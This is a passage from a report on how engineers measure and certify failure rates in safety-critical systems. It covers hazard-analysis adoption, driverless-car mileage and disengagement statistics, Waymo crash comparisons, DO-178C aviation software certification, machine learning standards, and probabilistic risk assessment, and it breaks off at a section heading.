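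Pfeffer and Sutton, in *The Knowing-Doing Gap* (2000), argued that companies often fail to act on what they know because of fear, or because they measure the wrong things. The interviews also support this, since some organisations feared blame and product teams were accountable for launches instead of risks. In health care, a framework by Damschroder and colleagues (2009) lists leaders' commitment, available resources and outside policies among the influences on whether an organisation implements a practice. All three came up in the interviews. But these theories include so many influences that they could explain almost any failure to adopt a method, so the match is weak evidence for any one theory.

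The evidence for outside rules is stronger. Martelaro and colleagues cite research suggesting that regulation drives most professional hazard analysis. Radiotherapy clinics, for example, have to analyse the risks of a new technique when they introduce it. This requirement can get a clinic to do a first analysis, but it may not make the method routine. A 2021 survey in Germany, which Wegener and colleagues cite, found that only about half of the participating clinics had ever updated their analysis. *An AI-assisted, failure mode-based toolkit for proactive risk management in radiotherapy* reports that such methods are still little used in health care despite regulatory expectations, and attributes this to shortages of time, staff and expertise.

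Ignorance of the methods explains some of the gap. Many of the people Rismani and colleagues interviewed knew something like FMEA, but parts of STPA were new to them. Neither interview study measured how many AI developers have heard of the methods. Rogers also distinguished knowing that a practice exists from knowing how to carry it out, and a five-minute explanation provides only the first. Training would help with the second, but it wouldn't give anyone the time or authority to use the methods.

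Lack of time and authority is the best-supported explanation, because practitioners in both studies raised it independently. But most of them worked on risk and might be inclined to blame product teams, and only two of the 30 people in the larger study were engineers. Two hundred hours is also not much work for a large company whose product has millions of users, unless the team has to repeat the analysis with every new model. Authority is harder to supply than time, because an analysis can't change a product if the people who did it have no say over the launch.

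Some teams may have good reasons to reject the methods. Martelaro and colleagues cite safety researchers who question how useful some forms of hazard analysis are in practice, and one company tried a new method and found it too complicated. A general assistant's functions and losses are as hard to list as its operational profile. Doshi and colleagues limit their approach to agents with one task because it is difficult to state precise safety requirements for an agent that can do anything. Most company agents have narrow jobs, though, so their developers could list the steps and ask how each might go wrong.

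## Driverless cars and failure rates per mile

A list of possible failures doesn't show how often any of them happens. For driverless cars, companies and researchers have gone on to count.

Road testing a driverless car is a reliability demonstration like the ones engineers run on pumps and factory tools. A failure is a crash, an injury or a death, and exposure is the distance driven. Test cars meet driving situations in the same proportions as customers' cars will, as long as the company tests on the roads, at the hours and in the weather in which its customers will travel.

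### The 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research institute RAND, asked how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it is as safe as human drivers. In 2013, 32,719 people died on US roads, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. If each mile counts as one demand, the probability of a death on each is 0.0000000109. The failure-free test at 95% confidence then takes

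n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover about 275 million miles. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths over that distance, so it would have only a 5% chance of passing a test that allows no deaths.

Kalra and Paddock also asked two harder questions, and repeated the calculations for injuries and crashes.

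| What the test should show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than this, with no failures in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below that of human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

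To show that a fleet causes 20% fewer deaths than human drivers, the test would have to continue until about 100 people had died. Showing a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles of driving. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone can't demonstrate safety before the cars go on sale, at least for deaths and injuries. At the time, Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles with 11 crashes, too little to show whether it injured fewer people than human drivers.

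The death rate for human drivers is uncertain. It fell from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and Kalra and Paddock noted that much of the decline came from improvements in vehicle design, which could continue. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), the rate has stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014. At 1.4, the failure-free test would take 214 million miles.

The blog post *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles* correctly objects that nobody could test human drivers to RAND's standard either. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would need about 23,000 years to meet it. But a licensing office can rely on the record of millions of similar drivers, and a new driving program has no such record. If the program has a fault, every car in the fleet has it.

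### Giving credit for earlier evidence

RAND's calculation ignores what the developer knew about the car before it reached the road. For example, the developer has usually run simulations and may have verified a simple backup system that stops the car when the main software fails. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) takes such evidence into account using a method called conservative Bayesian inference.

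An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a prior probability for every possible failure rate. Few assessors could justify all of these, and when the test produces no failures, the result depends heavily on them. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a target failure rate, ε, and the assessor's probability, θ, that the car already meets it. Many priors fit these two numbers, and the method uses the one that gives the least support to the reliability claim being assessed.

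Suppose the claim is that the car's death rate is no higher than the human rate, p, and the goal is a hundredth of that. For a test without deaths, the least favourable beliefs allow only two possibilities. With probability θ, the car only just meets the goal and has a death rate of ε. Otherwise its rate is just above p, because a car with a much higher rate would be less likely to pass the test. The chances of n miles without a death are about e^(−εn) for the good car and e^(−pn) for the bad one. After such a test, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that the car is the good one:

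θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

Setting this equal to the required confidence, c, and solving for n gives

n = ln[ c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ) ] / (p − ε)

The table applies the formula with c at 95%.

| Confidence before the road test that the goal is met | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

An assessor who starts with 90% confidence needs only a quarter of RAND's distance, while one who starts below about 50% needs more than RAND's distance. An assessor who starts at 95% needs no road test, because they already have the level of confidence the test is meant to establish.

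The saving therefore depends on whether anyone can justify being 90% sure, before any road testing, that a car is a hundred times safer than a human driver. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that confidence on a backup system simple enough to verify by conventional methods, since engineers can't yet prove that machine-learning software is correct. The method also can't support any claim stronger than the goal, however far the car drives.

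A single death eliminates the saving, because the test distance under the same method grows from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. Under the least favourable beliefs, the good car is now almost incapable of killing anyone, so a death is strong evidence that this car isn't the good one. In RAND's simpler approach, allowing for one death raises the distance only to about 435 million miles.

Software updates and moves to new cities also increase the miles required. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is 99% sure that the new version is at least as safe, the new version needs about 19 million more miles. If the assessor is only 80% sure, the new version needs about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the assessor having strong evidence that the old version met the goal, but only a weaker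 belief about how the two versions compare.

The method also assumes that conditions of use stay constant. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, call changes in the operational profile a major challenge for any argument based on field testing. Both papers use worked examples instead of assessing a company's own safety evidence, so they show that researchers have tried the method, but not that anyone has adopted it.

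### Disengagements in California

Deaths are too rare to use for comparing test fleets, so researchers have often used disengagements, in which a car leaves autonomous mode and a human driver takes over. California required companies testing on its roads to report disengagements and published the data. Hong and colleagues note that such data are otherwise scarce because companies consider them sensitive.

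Pan and colleagues reanalysed 479 disengagements that four companies reported between December 2017 and November 2019. The table gives their rates, with the monthly trends as percentages and 95% intervals calculated from their standard errors.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% | −5.1% to +1.0% |
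| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% | −9.1% to −4.7% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% | −20.4% to −6.2% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% | −3.6% to +5.5% |

Ranking the companies by disengagements per mile almost reverses the ranking by total disengagements. Waymo had the most disengagements, so its cars look the worst of the four by count alone, but they had the lowest rate. They drove about 2.7 million miles, or about 12,000 for each disengagement. Zoox's cars drove fewer than 100,000 miles, or about 1,700 for each disengagement.

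To find each company's trend, Pan and colleagues fitted the model

expected disengagements in month t = miles driven that month × e^(α + βt)

where α sets the starting rate and β the monthly change. A negative β means that the company's cars disengage less often per mile as time passes, which is reliability growth. For Waymo, β was −0.021, which would reduce the rate by about 40% over two years.

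Whether that decline is more than chance depends on how much the monthly counts vary. The standard model for counts, the Poisson distribution, assumes that events occur independently and that the variance equals the mean. Waymo averaged about nine disengagements a month, so chance alone would put most months between six and twelve. Under the Poisson model, β had a standard error of 0.011, and the decline was borderline statistically significant.

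But Waymo's counts had about twice the variance the Poisson model predicts. Pan and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying the standard error by the square root of 2.03, which raised it to 0.016. With that standard error, a decline of 0.021 could easily be due to chance. Pony AI's counts had three times the expected variance, but its decline was steep enough to remain significant.

The correction doesn't explain the extra variation. Pan and colleagues suggest that events may have clustered in some months, or that the routes and mix of cars may have changed. For Waymo, they recommend continuing to monitor instead of reporting progress. The data don't rule out improvement, since the interval includes a decline of 5% a month.

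### Why disengagements are a poor safety measure

Whether a disengagement occurs usually depends on the driver's decision as well as the car's behavior. A driver may take over out of caution when the car would have coped, or miss a dangerous mistake through inattention. Pan and colleagues point out that disengagement counts leave out hazardous behavior when nobody takes over.

A lower disengagement rate can therefore mean more danger. Suppose a car makes 100 dangerous mistakes in 100,000 miles and the driver catches 90 of them. The company reports 90 disengagements, and 10 mistakes go uncorrected. Suppose the software then improves and makes only 60 mistakes over the same distance, but the driver has come to trust it and catches only half. The company now reports 30 disengagements, a third as many as before, but 30 mistakes go uncorrected, three times as many.

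Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, warn of this effect and of the incentive for companies to improve their figures by telling drivers to intervene less or sending cars to easier roads. They fit reliability growth models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagement data, and recommend the forecasts for planning tests, but not for claiming that a car is safe.

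### Crash rates without a driver

Waymo opened a commercial taxi service in December 2018 and later removed the safety driver from its cars. Researchers could then compare crashes, because there was no longer a driver in the car to prevent them. Some of the crash data come from the US road safety regulator's Standing General Order, which has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles since 2021. The order doesn't collect each fleet's total mileage, so outsiders need another source of mileage data to calculate a crash rate per mile.

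*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises insurance research by Di Lillo and colleagues and two comparisons by Kusano and colleagues, who include Waymo employees. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a larger version of the insurance research.

| Comparison | Waymo miles | Human comparison group | Result for Waymo |
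|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues, 2024 | 7.1 million | Crash rates from earlier research | 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury, 55% fewer police-reported crashes |
| Di Lillo and colleagues, 2024 | 25.3 million | All drivers | 92% fewer injury claims, 88% fewer property claims |
| Di Lillo and colleagues, 2024 | 25.3 million | Newer cars with driver-assistance systems | 90% fewer injury claims, 86% fewer property claims |
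| Kusano and colleagues, 2025 | 56.7 million | Human crash rates for eleven crash types | Largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections |

The crash and insurance results measure different failures. If another driver hits a stationary Waymo car, that counts as a crash but probably won't lead to a successful claim against Waymo. Liability claims are therefore closer to a count of the accidents Waymo caused, which may be why they show a larger reduction than police-reported crashes.

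Sampling error is unlikely to explain reductions this large. At RAND's national rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, human drivers would injure about 44 people in 56.7 million miles. If a driverless fleet injured nine, the reduction would be about 80%, with a 95% interval from 61% to 91%. In 7.1 million miles, human drivers would injure five or six people, and if a fleet injured one, the difference would be of borderline statistical significance. Crashes are more common in cities, so real studies there can reach narrower intervals with the same mileage.

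Driving more miles doesn't correct for differences in how crashes are reported. Human drivers leave many minor crashes unreported, while a company under a reporting mandate has to disclose many of its own. Kalra and Paddock put the human rate at 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, or an estimated 382 with unreported crashes included. A fleet with 200 crashes of all kinds over the same distance would look 5% worse than human drivers on the first figure and 48% better on the second. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* therefore tests how its results change under different assumptions about which driverless and human-driven crashes would be reported to the police.

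The comparison also depends on which roads and drivers it covers. Waymo's 25.3 million miles were in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin, so the results provide little evidence of how it performs in snow or on country roads. The insurance researchers adjusted their human benchmark to the zip codes where Waymo drove, and added a second benchmark of newer cars with driver-assistance systems. Chen and Shladover (2024) looked only at San Francisco, comparing Waymo and Cruise with both Uber drivers and automated cars that had a human supervisor.

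Outsiders who calculate their own failure rates can easily combine failures and miles that don't cover the same driving. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divides incidents from a public database by the autonomous miles companies reported in California. It finds 1.67 incidents per million miles, compared with about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers. The paper advises caution because the incidents include near misses and come from several jurisdictions, while the mileage comes only from California.

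At the start of 2026, even Waymo had not driven the 275 million miles that RAND's calculation required for deaths. Waymo reported 170.7 million driverless miles by December 2025 and 200 million by February 2026. Even if nobody had died, 200 million miles would show only that the death rate was below about 1.5 per 100 million, which is higher than the human rate. If Waymo kept up that pace, it passed 275 million miles by about July. Kalra and Paddock were right that test fleets couldn't drive this far before release. Waymo accumulated the miles by carrying passengers, who were exposed to the risk while the evidence was being collected.

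### Why measurement went further than for chatbots

Outsiders could compare four companies over the same two years because California required companies to report disengagements. But the mandate did not ensure a good measure, and the resulting rates were a poor guide to safety. Crash rates are more useful because police, insurers and other drivers can recognise a crash and often keep their own records. By contrast, someone who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot may never find out that it was wrong.

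Ease of counting exposure explains less of the difference between car companies and AI companies. AI companies can count requests at least as easily as car companies can count miles, and many already do for billing. They don't publish those counts alongside the number of wrong answers.

The human benchmark probably matters more. Americans drive nearly three trillion miles a year and the government counts the deaths, so a driverless car's death rate can be compared with that of human drivers. The airline in the earlier example has no comparable figure for the staff who used to decide refund claims. It could get one by grading a sample of their decisions, which would take a few weeks of work and wouldn't require a national system like the one for crash records.

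Liability also works better for road accidents, because a driver whose car needs repairs usually makes a claim and the insurer records it. In the airline example, perhaps one wronged customer in a hundred pursues the matter. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* uses Waymo's mileage as the exposure for pricing liability insurance, so a measured failure rate could eventually affect a fleet's premiums.

Because the public distrusts driverless cars, a company with good figures has a reason to publish them. Google's self-driving project presented its road-testing record to Congress as early as 2016. The public record is one-sided, however, because companies with poor figures gain nothing by publishing them. All the large comparisons in the table concern Waymo.

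Companies and insurers now count driverless failures routinely, but there is less evidence that failure rates change decisions. Waymo started its taxi service before it had driven a tenth of RAND's 275 million miles. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023 after one of the company's cars had dragged a pedestrian, not because Cruise had exceeded a permitted number of crashes per mile. To use rates, a regulator would have to set a threshold and require mileage with every crash report.

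## Aircraft software and failure rates too low to test

Regulators require any failure that could destroy an airliner to be "extremely improbable", which they take to mean about one per billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. Human drivers, by comparison, cause about 270 deaths per billion hours at the 25 miles per hour that RAND assumed for its test fleet. A driverless fleet can eventually cover enough miles to be compared with those drivers, but no aircraft maker can run new software long enough to check it against 10⁻⁹ before it enters service. Regulators therefore judge the software by how engineers developed it.

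### The billion-hour target

Regulators derived the figure of 10⁻⁹ per hour from accident records. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of these accidents. Regulators didn't want new designs to do worse, so they allowed all systems together one such accident per ten million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them, giving each a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

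The limit is less extreme than it looks, because fleets fly so many hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a calculation that a catastrophic failure with a rate exactly at the limit has about a 10% chance of happening at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. That figure implies 100 million flight hours in total, or about nine hours a day for each aircraft. If all 100 possible failures were at the limit, the fleet would have ten accidents on average over the same period.

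By the formula for a failure-free test, 95% confidence again takes about 3 divided by the failure rate, this time in hours.

| Failure rate to demonstrate | Hours without failure | Time on one system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| 1 in 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

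The world's airlines together would need decades to fly that many hours. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, put the number of commercial jets in service at 27,012. If all of them ran the same software for nine hours a day, the test would take about 34 years, and the software would have to stay unchanged throughout.

### Two arguments from 1993

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA looked for ways to shorten the test and found none that worked for flight software. Their paper came out in the same year as Littlewood and Strigini's.

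Testing several copies at once does not shorten the test enough. Fault-tolerant flight computers are expensive, and Butler and Finelli write that budgets rarely allow more than ten. Testing ten copies would still take 34,000 years.

Engineers can shorten testing by feeding inputs to the software faster than in real life, but only if real inputs are rare. Butler and Finelli calculate that about 16 months of testing could establish a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour mission for a system that receives one input a day, if each test took a tenth of a second. But flight control software receives ten or more inputs a second and already uses much of its computer's capacity, so engineers can't speed up its tests much.

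Reliability growth models use the failures that engineers find and repair during testing, but they too would require impractically long tests. Butler and Finelli applied one such model to data from an earlier experiment. After the first repair, one program still failed on 98% of inputs. After the sixth, it failed on fewer than 1 in 1,000, and on average each repair had cut the failure rate to about a quarter. If that pace continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs. The 23rd fault would appear only once in about 10¹⁴ inputs, and at ten inputs a second engineers would wait 340,000 years to see it. This figure matches the length of the failure-free test only by coincidence. For the other five programs, the wait for the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

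Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in test data from a command and control system. Between the system's 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the system less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

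They also asked what a tester should believe after a test with no failures. For someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance of surviving another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, the software has a 99% chance of running without failure for the next ten hours, a 50% chance for the next 1,000 and a 0.1% chance for the next million. Testing alone therefore can't justify claims about periods much longer than the test. An assessor who wants to claim more needs a strong belief in the software's reliability that comes from something other than testing.

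A good development method is one possible source of such a belief. But if a method has succeeded on all n previous products, and the assessor had no earlier opinion of it, the chance that it succeeds on the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or about 92% after ten products. Success means that the product achieved the very low failure rate, and developers seldom have the records to show even one success. Mathematical proofs can also be wrong, and they apply to a formal description of the software and its surroundings, which may be incomplete. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining all this evidence would support somewhat stronger claims, but not claims of failure rates close to 10⁻⁹.

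### Why separately written programs fail together

Engineers get very reliable hardware from less reliable parts by installing spares. For software, they can ask three teams to write the same program separately and let the majority decide each output. Butler and Finelli give an example in which each version fails once in a million executions and the system runs once a second. The vote goes wrong only if at least two versions fail on the same input. If they fail independently, the probability of that is about

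3p² = 3 × (10⁻⁶)² = 3 × 10⁻¹²

per execution, or about one failure in 93 million hours. If instead the versions all fail on the same inputs, voting achieves nothing, and the system fails about once in 280 hours.

An experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson showed that independent failure is a poor assumption for separately written versions of a program. They had 27 versions written and ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, but they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

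Separate teams can make the same mistake, for instance because both misread an ambiguous requirement. Littlewood and Strigini describe a second reason, which applies even if the teams have nothing in common. Some inputs are harder than others, and a hard input is likely to defeat both teams. Let θ be the chance that a newly written version fails on a particular input, and p the average of θ over all inputs. Two independent teams both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs, this is

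p² + the variance of θ

which equals p² only if every input is equally hard. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard enough for a version to have a 10% chance of failing on them, and no version ever fails on the rest. Each version then fails on 1 input in 1,000. Multiplying suggests that two versions fail together on one input in a million, but they actually do so on one in 10,000.

Voting among versions still improves reliability. Daniels and Tudor cite a 1997 analysis of the Knight and Leveson data by Les Hatton, who found that three versions with a vote were five to nine times as reliable as one. If the versions had failed independently, the factor would have been roughly 480.

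Engineers could try to measure how often versions fail together, but joint failures can also be too rare to observe in testing. Butler and Finelli imagine two versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours. In a 100-year test, engineers would probably see no joint failures. If they concluded that the versions were independent, they would expect a joint failure only once in ten billion hours, when the true rate is a thousand times higher. Likewise, 90 runs of the chemical-hazard system in which three language models voted can't show how often the models share a rare mistake.

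### Certifying how the software was made

The aviation industry addresses this problem with DO-178C, a standard for airborne software that the US standards body RTCA published in 2011. Engineers first assess how much damage a software failure could do. This assessment determines the software's level, which sets how much work the standard requires.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Code the tests have to exercise |
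|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Every statement, every decision both ways, and every condition that can change a decision by itself |
| B | Hazardous | Every statement and every decision both ways |
| C | Major | Every statement |
| D | Minor | No set amount |
| E | No effect on safety | No set amount |

Developers write requirements for the software, refine them until programmers can work from them, and link each piece of code to the requirement it fulfils. They derive tests from the requirements and check which code the tests ran. If some code never ran, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the code shouldn't be there. At the higher levels, people other than the developers have to do more of the checking.

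DO-178C states that developing software to a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software", in a passage quoted by Daniels and Tudor. Engineers calculate the probabilities of hardware failures and add them up, but for software they show that they did the work its level requires. An earlier edition of the standard, quoted by Littlewood and Strigini, records that the committee examined ways to estimate the probability of remaining errors and found that none deserved enough confidence.

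The aviation industry knows the method that researchers often recommend to AI developers, but has declined to use it to approve software. IEC 61508, a safety standard used in other industries, does recommend statistical testing. One of its annexes lists the 3 billion failure-free hours needed to demonstrate the lowest failure rates it covers.

However, aviation's decision doesn't excuse AI developers from measuring, because it concerns failure rates too low to test. The airline agent in the earlier example fails on 3.2% of requests, which a few hundred graded runs would reveal. Aviation also replaced measurement with years of documented work on requirements and tests, while most of the startups surveyed for *AlphaEval* had no structured test set.

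### The dispute over aviation's record

Daniels and Tudor defend aviation's approach. They report that no airliner has crashed in passenger service because software developed to DO-178B, the 1992 edition, failed to do what its requirements specified. They also object to treating software failures as random. A program with a counter that overflows on the 65,536th run will pass 65,535 tests in a row and then fail, and one that mishandles 29 February could run for almost four years before failing. They would rather developers proved mathematically that code meets its requirements. Tudor's company sells a tool for doing this.

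Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, reply that the leap-day tester took a bad sample, since the test should cover all the dates on which the program will run. They agree that the service record is impressive, but it shows that some systems turned out to be very reliable after enormous use, which is different from knowing that a new system is very reliable before it flies. They add that citing 30 years of good experience is itself a statistical argument without numbers. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, also argues that the examples break the conditions under which statisticians would use the model.

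A 2015 post to a system safety mailing list, *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, infers a failure rate of about 10⁻⁸ per hour for the critical computers of aircraft like the Airbus A320, based on hundreds of millions of hours in service. This agrees with the formula, by which 300 million hours without failure support a claim of 10⁻⁸ per hour. Even a very successful aircraft type had shown only a tenth of the reliability that regulators require.

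The record also depends on what counts as a failure. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the software met its requirements, but those requirements led it to push the nose down after a sensor failed. Daniels and Tudor exclude such accidents from their count and conclude that requirements are now the weak point. A passenger would still count software that follows a dangerous requirement as having failed. Their count is therefore good evidence that software developed under DO-178B meets its requirements, but weaker evidence that it is safe.

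The two sides come closest to agreeing on what careful development can show. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, suggest treating it as evidence for a "probability of perfection", the probability that the software contains no faults. This can support a long-term claim that testing can't. If an assessor is justifiably 90% sure that a program has no dangerous fault, the chance that it ever causes a catastrophe is at most 10%, however long it flies. A failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour gives about the same chance over the life of a fleet of 1,000 aircraft. Zhao and colleagues interpret the work done for DO-178C as evidence of this kind, and conservative Bayesian inference can combine such a belief with test results.

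But somebody has to justify the 90%, and Littlewood and Strigini complain that nobody collects the evidence needed to do so, such as how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false. Strigini was still sceptical in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (2025), where he writes that expensive analyses are "so often wrong" when they claim that accidents are sufficiently improbable.

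Littlewood and Strigini also say that their 1993 paper did not set a fixed limit on what tests can show. Faster computers now let engineers simulate much longer tests. Littlewood and Strigini argue that as tests get longer, other doubts matter more, such as whether the simulator behaves like the real system and whether the program that checks the outputs is right.

### Where machine learning breaks the method

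Machine learning removes much of the evidence DO-178C relies on. The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains why conventional safety engineering doesn't carry over to components that learn from data.

Developers can't write complete requirements for a learned component. They can specify when landing gear should extend, but not which patterns of pixels show a runway or a car. Training examples replace the written specification, and no set of examples covers every possible input. An engineer trying to trace a decision back to a requirement has only the data and the training procedure to examine.

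Code coverage is also a much weaker measure of testing for neural networks. A conventional program has separate branches for separate situations, so an unexecuted branch indicates a situation nobody tested. A neural network performs nearly the same multiplications and additions on every image, so a handful of images can execute all its code while revealing almost nothing about how it handles fog. Its behavior depends on millions of learned numbers, which a reviewer can't read as instructions.

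Because a learned model's behaviour comes from data, it can also change with its surroundings even when the code doesn't. The National Academies describe a classifier that distinguished bears from dogs partly by the snow in the background. Medical imaging systems trained at a university hospital often do worse at hospitals with different patients. Training also tends to favour common cases, because a model can lower its average error by doing well on them even if it does badly on rare cases, which in aviation are often the dangerous ones.

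Mathematical proof, which Daniels and Tudor favour, can't yet replace the missing evidence. Existing methods can prove that certain small changes to an image won't alter a network's answer, but they don't scale to large networks. The National Academies conclude that engineers working on machine learning have to rely on testing instead, the method that aviation rejected for software 40 years ago.

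A learned component makes so many errors that testing it in flight would quickly reveal them. A camera system that examines ten images a second and misreads one in 1,000 makes 36 errors an hour. Most would be harmless, and the system could check one image against the next. But successive images look alike, so whatever made the first hard to read probably affects the second too, just as a hard input causes two separately written programs to fail.

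The National Academies propose that developers list the scenarios in which the system has to work, set an accuracy target for each according to the possible harm, and gather data to match. A separate team would collect its own test data and measure the error rate in each scenario, the calibration of the component's confidence estimates, and how well the system detects unfamiliar objects and conditions it was not designed for.

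This is operational-profile testing with more attention to rare cases. Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 1 in 1,000 in each of 200 scenarios takes about 600,000 independent examples, even if the system makes no errors. The estimates for unfamiliar objects still depend on the test objects resembling those the system will encounter later, and the National Academies point out that nobody can check this before the system enters service.

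### Aviation's standards for machine learning

Standards bodies have been working on the problem since 2019, when SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE formed a joint committee. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) examined whether the existing standards suit machine learning and what a new one would need. The committee then began drafting the new standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324.

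EUROCAE opened a draft to public comment in August 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation given to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that month, set June 2026 as the target for publication. Even if the committee met that target, developers would have had the final text for only about four months by October 2026. EUROCAE planned to finish the supporting information in mid-2027, along with a study of the gaps that remain for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) describes the draft as a process standard, which suggests that, like DO-178C, it will mainly govern how developers work.

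In guidance published in 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asked developers to define the conditions in which a learned component will operate and to show that their data cover those conditions. Developers also have to give a numerical bound on how much worse the component may perform on new data than on its training data. EASA followed this guidance with a first regulatory proposal in late 2025.

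The FAA's 2024 roadmap sets out principles instead of quantities to measure. It distinguishes AI that stays fixed after training from AI that keeps learning in service, and proposes starting with the fixed kind, for which earlier test results stay valid.

### Giving software an easier target

Engineers can also design the whole system so that no single program needs a failure rate of 10⁻⁹. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its main software-based protection system was allowed to fail on up to 1 in 1,000 demands because the station had other protection, including a hard-wired backup. Statistical testing eventually showed with high confidence that the system met this limit.

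An aircraft could use a learned component in a similar way. Suppose the component is allowed to fail once in 10,000 hours, and a simple conventional program monitors it and takes over when its output looks dangerous. Demonstrating this rate takes 30,000 failure-free hours, or about four months with ten systems running continuously. To reach an overall failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the monitor may miss no more than 1 in 100,000 of the component's failures. Engineers can develop the monitor under DO-178C because it has requirements to trace and code small enough to review. They still have to show that conditions that confuse the component, such as fog or glare, don't also make the monitor miss the failure.

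## Probabilistic risk assessment in spaceflight, nuclear power and frontier AI

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) estimates the probability of an accident by combining the probabilities of the events that lead to it, so it can be used for accidents too rare to estimate by counting. For example, an aircraft designer does a small PRA by multiplying a component's failure rate by the share of failures its monitor misses. The spaceflight and nuclear power sectors both turned against PRA before adopting it. Frontier AI developers mostly describe risk using capability levels and words rather than probabilities.

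### Event trees and shared causes

An event tree begins with an initiating event and branches at each safeguard, depending on whether it works. In *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Wellock (2021), the historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), reproduces an NRC teaching example in which the initiating event is a jump from an aeroplane and the safeguards are a main parachute and a reserve. For illustration, this report uses an invented failure rate of 1 in 1,000 jumps for the main parachute.

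The reserve parachute's failure probability comes from a fault tree, which works backwards from a failure to its causes. The reserve fails if it tangles or if nothing opens it. Nothing opens it only if the rip cord breaks and the automatic opener also fails, and the opener fails if its altimeter or battery fails. The analyst adds the probabilities when any one cause is enough and multiplies them when several causes have to coincide. Adding is nearly exact when the probabilities are small. If the altimeter and battery each fail 1 time in 200, the opener fails 1 time in 100. If the rip cord also breaks 1 time in 100, nothing opens the reserve 1 time in 10,000. Adding a 1 in 1,000 chance of tangling gives a total failure probability of 1.1 in 1,000.

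| Main parachute | Reserve parachute | Outcome | Share of jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens | Not needed | Safe landing | 99.9% |
| Fails | Opens | Safe landing | 0.0999% |
| Fails | Fails | Death | 0.00011% |

A club that makes 10,000 jumps a year would expect one death in about 90 years.

The multiplication in the last row assumes that the two parachutes fail independently. Suppose the same person packs both, and on 1 jump in 100,000 makes a mistake that ruins both. The club should then expect a death every nine years. Almost all the risk now comes from the packer, and a third parachute packed by the same person would hardly reduce it. NASA's *Multi Purpose Habitat PRA Training* warns of the same problem with two valves that are designed and made similarly and work in the same environment.

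### NASA drops the numbers

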